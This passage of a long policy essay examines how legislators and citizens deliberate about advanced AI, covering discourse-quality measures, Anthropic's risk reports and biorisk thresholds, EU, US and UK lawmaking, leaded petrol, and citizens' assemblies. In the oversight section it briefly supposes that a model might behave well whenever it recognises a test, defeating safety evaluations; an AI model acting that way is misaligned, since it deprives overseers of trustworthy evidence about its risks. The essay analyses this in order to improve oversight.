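The Discourse Quality Index comes closer to measuring long-form deliberation. Trained readers score each speech in a debate on whether the speaker gives reasons, appeals to the common good, respects opposing arguments and looks for compromise. A legislator who demands licences for AI companies without saying why gets the lowest score for justification. One who gives a reason but doesn't explain how it supports the demand gets a slightly higher score, and only complete arguments get a high one.

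The EMI score cannot make these distinctions. A speech that piles up statistics and ignores every objection could score very well on it. But people have to read every speech to apply the Discourse Quality Index, so studies usually cover only a few debates, and the index offers no record of change over a century. *From DQI to C-DQI* (2026) describes an attempt to automate the index. That would be valuable if it works, but *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (2025) points out that such systems need many speeches that people have already labelled well.

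### Speeches for clips and speeches by AI

Social media lets politicians choose and publish their own clips without a news editor. At a Supreme Court confirmation hearing in 2022, Senator Ben Sasse blamed some of his colleagues' bad behaviour on their wish to perform for the cameras. Such performances may win votes. Ju Yeon Park (2023) found that members of the House who did more grandstanding in committee hearings, making political statements instead of seeking information, went on to win a larger share of the vote. Her data stop in 2016, before TikTok reached the United States, so they don't show whether short-form video has made grandstanding more common. The C-SPAN results suggest that a new audience can change how members talk, but C-SPAN shows whole debates, which is very different from a feed of clips.

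AI has begun to write some of the speeches. In January 2023, Congressman Jake Auchincloss read a ChatGPT-written speech in the House as a demonstration. In 2025, the British MP Tom Tugendhat mocked colleagues for beginning with "I rise to speak", an American phrase that he took as a sign of ChatGPT. Politicians have long read speeches written by their staff, and a good AI draft could include evidence that a busy member would never have found, but the member may still be unable to answer a question about it.

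AI drafts will make speeches harder to use as evidence of how politicians reason. Chatbots produce text that sounds factual, so the EMI score could rise while members understood less of what they said. Language models also do part of the rating for the revised score, and they may favour the style of other language models. *ParliaBench* (2025), a test of AI-written speeches for the British parliament, also has a language model judge whether the logic is sound and whether the speech would influence a debate, but a high mark would not show that any legislator had followed the argument.

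### What happens off the floor

Woodrow Wilson wrote in 1885 that "Congress in its committee-rooms is Congress at work". Most of the detailed reasoning about a bill still happens in committees, in private negotiations and among staff, and studies of floor speeches capture almost none of it. In late 2023, for example, senators held nine closed-door forums on AI with company heads, researchers and campaigners. What they learned there would affect the EMI score only if they repeated it in a speech.

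Legislators may even make better arguments in closed meetings. Jürg Steiner and colleagues, who helped develop the Discourse Quality Index, compared debates in several countries and found that politicians treated each other with more respect behind closed doors than in public. Committee chairs' high scores also suggest that some evidence from committees reaches the floor, though chairs may just have more bills to explain.

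Deliberation has declined in congressional committees too. Jonathan Lewallen, Sean Theriault and Bryan Jones (2016) studied thousands of hearings since the 1970s and found that they had become more one-sided and spent less time on possible solutions. This is more worrying for AI policy than the trend in floor speeches, because a committee has to work out which tests would catch a dangerous model and how a company might get round them. A committee that hears only from witnesses who agree with its majority is unlikely to find the loopholes in those tests.

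## What overseeing advanced AI demands of officials

Legislators and regulators who oversee advanced AI have to find loopholes in testing laws, read developers' accounts of their models' risks, and judge tests that experts dispute. They also have to decide where stricter duties should begin, act before anyone comes to harm, and revise the rules as the systems change.

### The tasks

The reading alone is heavy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August by the American company that makes the Claude models, is 186 pages long. More than sixty of those pages cover misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument rests on eight main claims. One is that severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, each of which shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely"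 or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can make a strong case if they are fairly independent. But if all four would fail for the same reason, for instance because the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, they are little stronger than one. To judge the claim, a reader has to keep all four in mind at once.

News coverage was a poor substitute for the report. Anthropic had raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) described that risk as one of "smaller hazards". Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that most other coverage led with the same rating. That coverage therefore passed over a more serious disclosure in Section 4 of Anthropic's report. For eleven months, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological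 weapons had not run on the platforms where about 50,000 people gave Anthropic feedback on its models. Anthropic later searched the roughly 133 million exchanges those people generated and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 of these came from its own teams or from deliberate safety testing.

Judging disputed tests takes expertise as well as patience. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". It considered this evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because other evidence had since appeared. An official deciding how far to trust the company's next report would need to know about the criticism as well as the conclusion.

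The thresholds at which stricter duties begin can be hard to interpret even when a company publishes them. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some with AI and some with only the internet. The internet-only group scored 25 per cent, and Anthropic seemed to set the threshold for significant extra risk at five times that baseline, or 125 per cent. That makes sense only if scores can exceed 100 per cent, and Anthropic had not published the scale. Readers would notice this problem only if they read closely enough to do the simple arithmetic.

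Officials may also have to act on a risk that nobody can confirm. In 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. Anthropic did this voluntarily, but a regulator might have to impose such protections on a company that objects, and defend the decision in court without being able to show that anyone had been harmed.

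The rules also go out of date quickly. In its August report, Anthropic changed its own thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. It has also suggested, in a proposed framework for legislation, that a government agency review at least once a year which developers the law should cover. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations.

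### An example: does a model add to biological risk?

Anthropic uses two thresholds for a model's ability to help people make chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and held that view "with some uncertainty".

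In November 2026 it reached the same conclusion about the next version, Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review of the company's safety documents, quotes much of the evidence. Experts graded research plans that teams had written with the model. No plan had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. But the graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days to reproduce work done with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released that September.

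Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had probably not crossed the threshold, but he doubted that this way of testing would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened, and he wanted to know what score would have counted as crossing it. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an earlier outside report on the previous version, accepted Anthropic's conclusion but noted that the judgement might depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check.

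An official would also come across a reassuring trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best mid-2025 AI models with the safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

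Too few people finished for the trial to show whether AI affects the completion rate. It would probably have missed even a doubling, and its results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. People with AI got further through the intermediate steps, however, and when Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by about 40 per cent, with a wide margin of error.

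AI made a much larger difference on biology tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports accuracy of about 5 per cent for novices with only the internet and just over 17 per cent for those with AI, roughly three and a half times as high. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

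The trial with novices has little relevance to the decision about Mythos 5.2. It tested beginners, which is relevant to CB-1, and Anthropic already treats its recent models as having reached that threshold. CB-2 is about replacing experts. The models in the trial were also more than a year older. An official would be wrong to cite the trial in support of Anthropic's judgement, even though the trial's results, the judgement and Mowshowitz's doubt could all be correct.

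The decision also depends on what happens if the judgement is wrong. Let *p* be the chance that the model has in fact crossed the threshold, *H* the harm that stronger safeguards would then prevent, and *C* their cost, including the legitimate research they would block. The safeguards are worth having if

*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*H*.

If the harm would be 200 times the cost of the safeguards, a chance of more than 0.5 per cent is enough to justify them, so Anthropic could be 99 per cent sure that its model was below the threshold and still have good reason to apply them. In practice, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with expanded biological safeguards even though it judged that the model fell short of CB-2, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes formal warning levels between the two thresholds,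 because companies already make decisions in that gap.

Specialists could do most of the work in this example.

| What an official needs to know | Who can find out | What the official still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| How large an effect could the trial have missed? | A statistician | Read a short note |
| Do the company's exercises resemble the hard steps in making a weapon? | Biologists with security clearance | Check that they are independent of the company |
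| Did the testers get the best performance the model can give? | A testing institute with access to the model | Make sure it gets access before release |
| What chance of being wrong is acceptable? | Nobody else | Weigh the whole argument |

The last row calls for long-form deliberation because it involves weighing a small chance of mass death against smaller but certain losses, and no technical qualification entitles somebody to make that choice for everyone else. An official with good advisers could probably decide well after reading twenty pages carefully rather than 186. METR, for example, summarized its main findings about Anthropic's earlier argument in about a page. The quality and independence of the advisers therefore matter at least as much as the official's stamina.

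Independence is currently the weaker point. Ho and Berg concluded that outsiders could do little more than trust the companies' biological tests, and that companies have an incentive to test too little. Independent testers often get no access to a model before its release. This arrangement may work particularly badly for biology because, as SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues, dangerous ability is harder to observe and measure there than in hacking.

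### The European Union

Legislators have tried for several years to write rules for AI, so their record offers some evidence about what hinders oversight. If poor deliberation were the main obstacle, the weakest rules should come from places where officials did not understand AI.

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications, were due in August 2026. In June 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products, according to the Council's announcement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The delay left the duties for the most capable models in place, so it matters less for the control of advanced AI than for job applicants.

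Part of the explanation for the AI Act's delay is practical. The technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported that the Commission also blamed member states for failing to implement the law. Both are failures of capacity and speed, and neither suggests that officials in Brussels had lost the ability to follow an argument.

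Lobbying and competition with other countries explain the direction of the change better. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE says in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that it has led the industry's calls to simplify the Act since early 2025. The digital industry's spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. These campaign groups compared the Commission's data protection proposals with the companies' lobbying papers and found close similarities. Similar wording does not prove that the companies caused the changes, because the Commission also wanted European firms to catch up with American ones, and the Trump administration had attacked Europe's technology rules. The lobbyists also did not get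 everything they wanted, since the trade group CCIA complained that the Commission's proposal did not raise the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk.

There were also signs of poor deliberation. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal*, from a network of digital rights groups, criticises weak evidence, a rushed timetable and the lack of a proper impact assessment. Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) shows that governments had eight days in February 2026 to comment in writing on a revised text. The European Ombudsman had found in November 2025 that the Commission interpreted "urgency" too broadly when it prepared three other sets of proposals and had no procedure to keep urgent law-making transparent and based on evidence.

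These faults arose because the negotiators had to finish before August 2026, when the high-risk rules would have applied automatically. Even DIGITALEUROPE, which wanted the delay, complained that time pressure was distorting the debate. And 21 of the 27 governments sent comments within the eight days, so they could still do detailed work. Parliament approved the result by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

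### California and New York

California's legislature passed the safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after much of the industry campaigned against it. He then asked a group of academics to study the problem, and their report influenced SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. McKay reported in *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* that OpenAI and Meta lobbied against that bill too. The process involved a good deal of long-form deliberation, and the resulting law was weaker than SB 1047. Supporters of SB 53 would reply that the academics improved it by focusing on transparency, where there was more agreement.

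California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and the results of their risk assessments. They must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, or within a day if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the office a summary of the risks from models they use internally, as Wilson Sonsini's *California enacts major AI safety legislation for frontier AI developers* (2025) explains. These duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue.

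The public will see little of what the state receives. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). The office will publish summaries from 2027, but they will not identify the models, as Johnson (2025) reported for CalMatters. The law therefore relies on a few officials, in an agency better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes, to recognise a warning in technical reports. If they miss it, almost nobody outside will be able to correct them. This is the clearest American case where the argument about declining reasoning could apply directly, though the remedy would be to hire specialists.

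New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 by large majorities. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law and cut the maximum first fine to $1 million. Companies had lobbied hard, and they had a reasonable argument that two large states should not impose different rules on the same model. A political group funded by AI investors and executives had also announced that it would campaign against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. The legislature understood the subject well enough to write a strict bill, so weak reasoning is a poor explanation for the later amendments.

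### Congress and the United Kingdom

In his 2023 executive order, President Biden told agencies to focus on biological threats, among others, when testing AI, and set a lower computing threshold for models trained on biological data, as Peppin (2025) noted. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. He could do so without Congress because it had never made the order's requirements law. Congress also passed no general safety law for advanced AI in 2025.

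Partisanship doesn't fully explain why Congress has passed so little AI legislation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, so the parties could agree to oppose a measure. Many members also feared that regulation would help China overtake the United States, and Congress has trouble passing laws on most subjects, technical or not.

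Legislators have acted quickly on an AI harm that anyone can grasp from one example, and slowly on harms that take a long argument to explain. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act with almost no opposition. The act requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI fakes. The EU law that postponed rules for high-risk AI also banned AI tools that undress people in photographs. This pattern supports the argument about deliberation, because legislators who struggled with long arguments would act this way. But lobbying would produce the same pattern, since few respectable companies defend software that undresses people.

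Britain has had perhaps the best technical advice on AI of any country but some of the weakest law, which suggests that expertise alone does not produce regulation. In 2023 it set up the first government institute for testing advanced AI, now called the AI Security Institute, with initial funding of £100 million. The institute recruited researchers from leading companies and has tested models before their release. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models, but it had published no bill by the end of 2025. Ministers wanted investment from American technology companies and did not want a dispute with the US government.

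Lahlou (2025) argues in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* that governments face more information and complexity than they can process, and that the burden of oversight pushes them to leave decisions to the market. Such overload would affect even officials with excellent concentration. The argument fits Europe's missed deadlines well, but Lahlou does not measure how overloaded any government is.

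### Technical advice for legislators

From 1974 the US Congress had its own source of long technical analysis, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw about 140 permanent staff, who wrote some 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to computer security. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter concluded in a study for the OTA that President Reagan's plan to shield the country from nuclear missiles had very little chance of working perfectly. The Pentagon demanded that the OTA withdraw the study, but the OTA asked outside experts to check it and stood by it. Congress kept funding the programme, although it gave Reagan less than he asked for.

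The new Republican majority closed the office in September 1995, saving about $22 million a year. Critics complained that its reports could take two years and arrive after the decision, and some Republicans thought it favoured Democrats. That year the House also cut its committee staff by about a third, and staffing has never returned to its earlier level. Congress therefore chose to give up much of its ability to study technical questions at length. It did so to save money and strengthen the party leadership, more than a decade before the first iPhone.

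Several proposals to revive the OTA have failed. In 2019 a House committee approved $6 million to restart it, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. A review that Congress had commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening existing agencies instead. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has since grown to more than 100 people. The British parliament has had a small science office since 1989. In December 2025, an Irish parliamentary committee on AI made 85 recommendations, including that it become permanent and that Ireland create a national register of AI risks (SCL, *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*, 2025).

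AI safety institutes test models, whereas an office like the OTA compares possible laws and explains what each would achieve. Most institutes belong to the executive branch, so a legislature that relies on them gets its advice from the branch it is supposed to check. A new government can also redirect them. The Trump administration, for example, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and gave it the additional task of opposing burdensome foreign regulation.

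### What officials know, and what they ask chatbots

Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local policymakers in the United States in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Many felt underprepared and too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, though a majority favoured government oversight. However, few local officials will ever regulate an advanced model, and those who feel uninformed may still be able to learn.

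Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested how to interest legislators in AI policy by emailing more than 7,000 state legislators. Some emails told a story about a person whom AI had affected, and others gave expert information. Both kinds attracted more clicks and other signs of interest than a plain message, and the stories did about as well as the expert information. Stories may be enough to get a legislator to open a briefing, but the researchers did not examine what legislators did with the material afterwards.

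Officials have also begun to consult chatbots. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in August 2025 that he often used them for a second opinion. In Britain, New Scientist obtained records showing that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The US House of Representatives announced in September 2025 that it would give thousands of its staff access to Microsoft's AI assistant.

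A chatbot could help officials who use it to question material they have already read. In the experiment by Zhi and colleagues, people with enough time did better when they started on their own and consulted AI later. Careless use can lead to serious errors. In 2024, Alaska's education department published a draft policy on mobile phones in schools citing studies that did not exist. The head of the department had used AI to write it. Anyone could discover the mistake by looking up the references, as a journalist did. It would be much harder to notice that a chatbot had left out the weakest step in a company's safety argument.

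Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, assesses the company's argument about misalignment in a section of its August 2026 risk report. This may be a useful extra check, but a regulator who asked Claude to summarise the report would be relying on the same system for the evidence, the review and the summary.

### Leaded petrol and the age of print

If the decline of reading has made societies worse at handling technical risk, they should have done better when print dominated. Leaded petrol is a fair test, since the United States had high literacy, thriving newspapers and no television when companies began selling it in 1923.

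Engineers at General Motors discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, though doctors already knew lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers who made the additive at a New Jersey refinery died after suffering delusions and convulsions, and newspapers covered the deaths heavily. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol. In May 1925 the US Surgeon General called a conference in Washington, where companies, unions and scientists argued in public. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had warned that the poisoning would develop so slowly that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public and the government noticed.

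The Surgeon General appointed a committee of experts, which had about seven months to investigate. It examined 252 drivers and garage workers and reported in January 1926 that it had found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer exposure might reveal harm that its short study could not, and urged the government to continue the research. The government did not continue it, and the industry paid for most of the research over the next forty years.

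Long arguments about leaded petrol were available, and Henderson's was right. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to leaded petrol had cost Americans alive in 2015 an average of 2.6 IQ points each, more than the Norwegian study attributed to ten years of cable television. Henderson's argument lost because the benefit was immediate, the harm was slow, and officials treated a short study that found nothing as permission to go ahead. They also left later studies to the companies that sold the product. Officials could repeat each of these mistakes with AI, however much they read.

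One disaster cannot show that societies in the age of print generally handled technical risk badly. In 1921 an international labour conference adopted a convention against white lead in most indoor paint, and several European countries ratified it within a few years. The United States did not, and American companies went on selling lead paint for decades. These countries had similar newspapers and access to the same science but reached opposite decisions, which suggests that politics and industry mattered more than reading.

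Sustained reasoning did matter in the end. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that people in industrial countries carried far more lead than was natural, contradicting what the lead industry's scientists had taught for decades. Later studies linked small amounts of lead to lower intelligence in children. The Environmental Protection Agency, founded in 1970, began reducing lead in petrol that decade, helped by the need to protect the catalytic converters in new cars, which lead ruined. The final American ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996, more than seventy years after Henderson's warning.

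## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls on AI

Specialists can estimate how likely an AI system is to cause serious harm, but they have no special right to decide how much of that risk everyone else should accept. A citizens' assembly puts such questions to a group of residents picked by lottery, who hear evidence, deliberate over several days and make recommendations. If most adults can still reason at length but seldom choose to, an assembly gives a few of them the time and a reason to do it.

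### How an assembly works

*Assembling an Assembly Guide*, by DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes assemblies, divides organisers' work into tasks before, during and after the meetings. Two assemblies on AI illustrate this work. Belgium's foreign ministry ran one in early 2024, when the country held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. The AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, ran the other with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The figures for both come from the Belgian presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) and the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

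| | Belgium | French-speaking Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Letters sent to randomly chosen people | 16,200 | 7,000 |
| People willing to take part | 1,170 (7.2%) | 177 (2.5%) |
| Members | 60 | 40 |
| Meetings | Three weekends | Two weekends |

Volunteers never match the population exactly, so organisers adjust the lottery. Half of the Belgian invitations went to people in less favourable social and economic circumstances, who accept less often. In Switzerland, where 49 per cent of the volunteers had a degree, the organisers weighted each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the group closer to targets for age, sex, education and political position. Seats went to 15 of about 87 graduates (17 per cent) and 25 of about 90 other volunteers (28 per cent).

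Organisers also try to stop people dropping out for practical reasons. The Belgian organisers paid each member €320, arranged childcare and offered hotel rooms to people who lived far away. Only three of the 60 members left before the end.

The members then learn about the subject. In Lausanne they heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, questioned two members of the national parliament, and heard more experts the next day. The Belgian organisers worried that an opening lecture would frame the whole debate, so they began with demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, let members write down their questions, and had experts answer them. A committee of specialists in AI, deliberation and government oversaw the process.

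Most of the deliberation happens in small groups with a trained facilitator, who makes sure quiet people get to speak. The Swiss members identified eight clusters of issues in their first weekend and cut them to five in the second. Five groups each took one issue, agreed on its aims and drafted proposals. The whole assembly debated the drafts, voted where it disagreed, and corrected the wording together on a large screen. In Belgium, members voted on each message and could explain their objections. Almost everyone approved every message, but one man abstained on the last because he felt he had hardly been able to join the debate.

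### How a deliberative poll differs

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, proposed the deliberative poll in 1988. Researchers survey a random sample, send its members a balanced briefing, and bring them together for a day or a weekend. Small groups discuss the subject and agree on questions for a panel of experts with opposing views. Participants then answer the survey again in private. In the better studies, a comparison group that did not attend also answers both surveys.

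Participants in a deliberative poll don't draft a joint text, which reduces the pressure to go along with the group. These polls also involve more people, usually several hundred, so their results have smaller margins of error. When opinion is evenly split, the margin of error for a random sample of *n* people is about 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), or 15 percentage points for 40 people and 4 for 500. A vote of 24 to 16 in the Swiss assembly would therefore have been weak evidence of what most people in the region would think, even if the 40 had been a random sample.

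The drawback of deliberative polls is that participants can only react to proposals others wrote. Members of a citizens' assembly can come up with ideas the organisers never thought of, and they have to explain them.

### Knowledge, opinions and lasting effects

Some of the best evidence that ordinary people learn from deliberation comes from an American field experiment. In 2006 Kevin Esterling, Michael Neblo and David Lazer arranged for twelve members of Congress to discuss immigration online with small groups of randomly chosen constituents. Those who got this chance learned more about immigration policy than those who did not, mainly because they paid more attention to the subject in their own time. People who had known little about politics learned as much as the rest. This supports the view that many people ignore policy because they have no reason to study it.

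Cynthia Farrar and colleagues (2010) tested whether the discussions themselves change opinions. At a deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, half of the participants discussed a proposed airport expansion and then the sharing of tax revenue between towns, while the other half discussed them in the reverse order. The researchers surveyed everyone between the two discussions to separate the effect of talking about a subject from the effect of attending. Discussion clearly changed opinions on revenue sharing, which few people had thought about, but not on the airport, which was already a local controversy. Rules for testing AI models are much more like revenue sharing, because few people have thought about them.

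The largest well-known American case, America in One Room, brought 523 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend in 2019. Fishkin and colleagues (2021) compared them with 844 people who stayed at home. Republicans and Democrats who attended moved closer together on many policies and came to dislike each other less. About a year later, the participants were still more politically engaged than the comparison group and had voted differently. This is good evidence of a lasting effect on political engagement, but it doesn't show that participants kept their new policy opinions. People who agree to spend a weekend discussing politics may be unusually willing to change their minds.

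The evidence from assemblies on AI is much weaker. The Belgian organisers gave members the same questionnaire before and after the assembly, but it asked about attitudes, not knowledge. Average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. Worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8, and agreement that it threatens jobs fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The Swiss members also became more favourable to AI on average.

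Neither assembly had a comparison group. Members may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, or they may have warmed to AI after several days with people who work on it. The Belgians still supported regulation despite their greater trust, asking for stricter treatment of deepfakes and for human control of important decisions.

### What Belgium and Switzerland recommended

The Belgian panel had to describe how it wanted AI to develop in Europe and what European institutions and companies should focus on over the next five years. Its nine messages included calls to use AI to help workers without replacing them, teach critical thinking, account for AI's environmental harm and keep people involved in decisions about medicine and war. It also wanted the EU to lead negotiations on global agreements. Members were surprised to learn that the EU's AI Act treated deepfakes as low risk,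 and wanted the EU to treat them as high risk.

That request came too late. Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024) reported that the panel presented its results to politicians and companies on 25 May 2024, but the Council had given the Act its final approval four days earlier. Press Club Brussels noted the gap between the members' concerns and the Act's contents. The Belgian foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, said that the panel's vision would inspire and inform policy, but this did not commit anyone to act. The EU has since banned AI tools that undress people in photographs, one of the abuses the panel worried about, but the scandal over such images from Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, is a much more likely cause than the panel.

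None of the nine messages dealt with people losing control of AI or with AI-designed weapons. The closest were the calls for human responsibility in war and for global agreements, for which members cited nuclear weapons as a precedent. The organisers gave members a general introduction to AI but otherwise kept its workings out of the discussions, because they saw members' expertise as "social and human, not technological" and feared that technical advice would soon be out of date. Both reasons are sensible, but a panel that hasn't heard how companies test their models can't judge whether the tests are good enough.

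The Swiss assembly chose its own issues. It proposed a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for works made by humans. In the survey that the organisers sent with the invitations, 63 per cent of the 734 respondents were very or extremely worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members shared some of this worry and called for limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself in the preamble to their proposals. But none of the proposals in the English edition, which prints 19 of the 20, sets such a limit.

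The format may be partly to blame. Members drafted and approved all the proposals in one day, and a paragraph about a label or a training course is easier to write than one about how much an AI system should be allowed to do unsupervised. The EPFL AI Center describes the results as a basis for further academic and political reflection, and no public body had promised to respond to them.

### Ireland's unanswered calls

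Ireland has more experience with citizens' assemblies than almost any other country, and its parliament has shown interest in holding one on AI. IPPOSI, which brings together patients, scientists and industry, has already convened a smaller group, a jury of 24 people that met from September to December 2024 to consider AI in health care. The jury called AI "a defining opportunity for Ireland" but wanted strong legislation and regulation to ensure its ethical use, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). Because its subject was health care, the jury had little room to consider severe risks outside medicine.

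In December 2025 the Irish parliament's committee on AI called for a national assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology, according to the broadcaster RTÉ. Niamh Smyth, the junior minister for AI, responded in parliament in February 2026 that a "civic open discussion" was "a really good idea" (official record of the Oireachtas, 2026), but she did not promise an assembly.

The committee repeated its call in June. Its vice-chair, James Geoghegan, argued that AI would affect every part of society and that earlier assemblies had "generated real momentum for action", according to a statement from his party, Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A week later the prime minister, Micheál Martin, took 20 questions from members of parliament about the national AI strategy. His opening answer, in the record of the Oireachtas (2026), mentioned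 a proposed forum where government, unions and employers would discuss AI at work, but did not mention an assembly.

In October Martin planned to set up and chair a cabinet committee on AI, according to The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026). In November Geoghegan was still proposing an assembly, according to The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses* (2026). His party belongs to the governing coalition, so the idea has some support within it. Both houses of parliament would have to pass a resolution to create an assembly, which would operate independently of the government, as Martin explained in the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025).

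### Other assemblies, and polls with company sponsors

Several groups have considered narrower questions. In 2019, two British juries of 18 people each spent five days on what to do when an AI system can be accurate or easy to explain, but not both. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients. They gave explanations more weight in hiring and criminal justice, where people may want to challenge a decision. The jurors needed no technical training to make this sensible distinction.

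In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends in 2026 to discuss how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Their subjects included bias, accuracy and the environmental effects of data centres. Asking about severe risks would have served little purpose, because a county has no power over how companies develop advanced models.

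Taiwan is the best example of quick results. In March 2024 its digital ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers and brought together about 450 people online to discuss fraud, including fake celebrity advertisements made with AI. Participants wanted platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that required this. The government already wanted to act and many people were angry about the scams, so the discussion may have influenced what the law said more than whether it passed.

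Companies have paid for the largest deliberative polls on AI. In October 2023 Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford ran one for Meta with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed what information chatbots should draw on and how human they should seem. Majorities in each country accepted human-like chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to a chatbot. In 2025 the laboratory ran another poll, for companies including Meta, Oracle and PayPal, about AI agents that carry out tasks for their users. Participants in India and the United States were more comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks than handling health or money, and wanted people to approve important actions first.

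Both polls asked how a product should behave, which its makers can decide for themselves. Neither asked whether the companies should build more powerful systems or who should be able to stop them. A company might well welcome advice on how its product should behave but not want to ask a random sample of the public the other two questions.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

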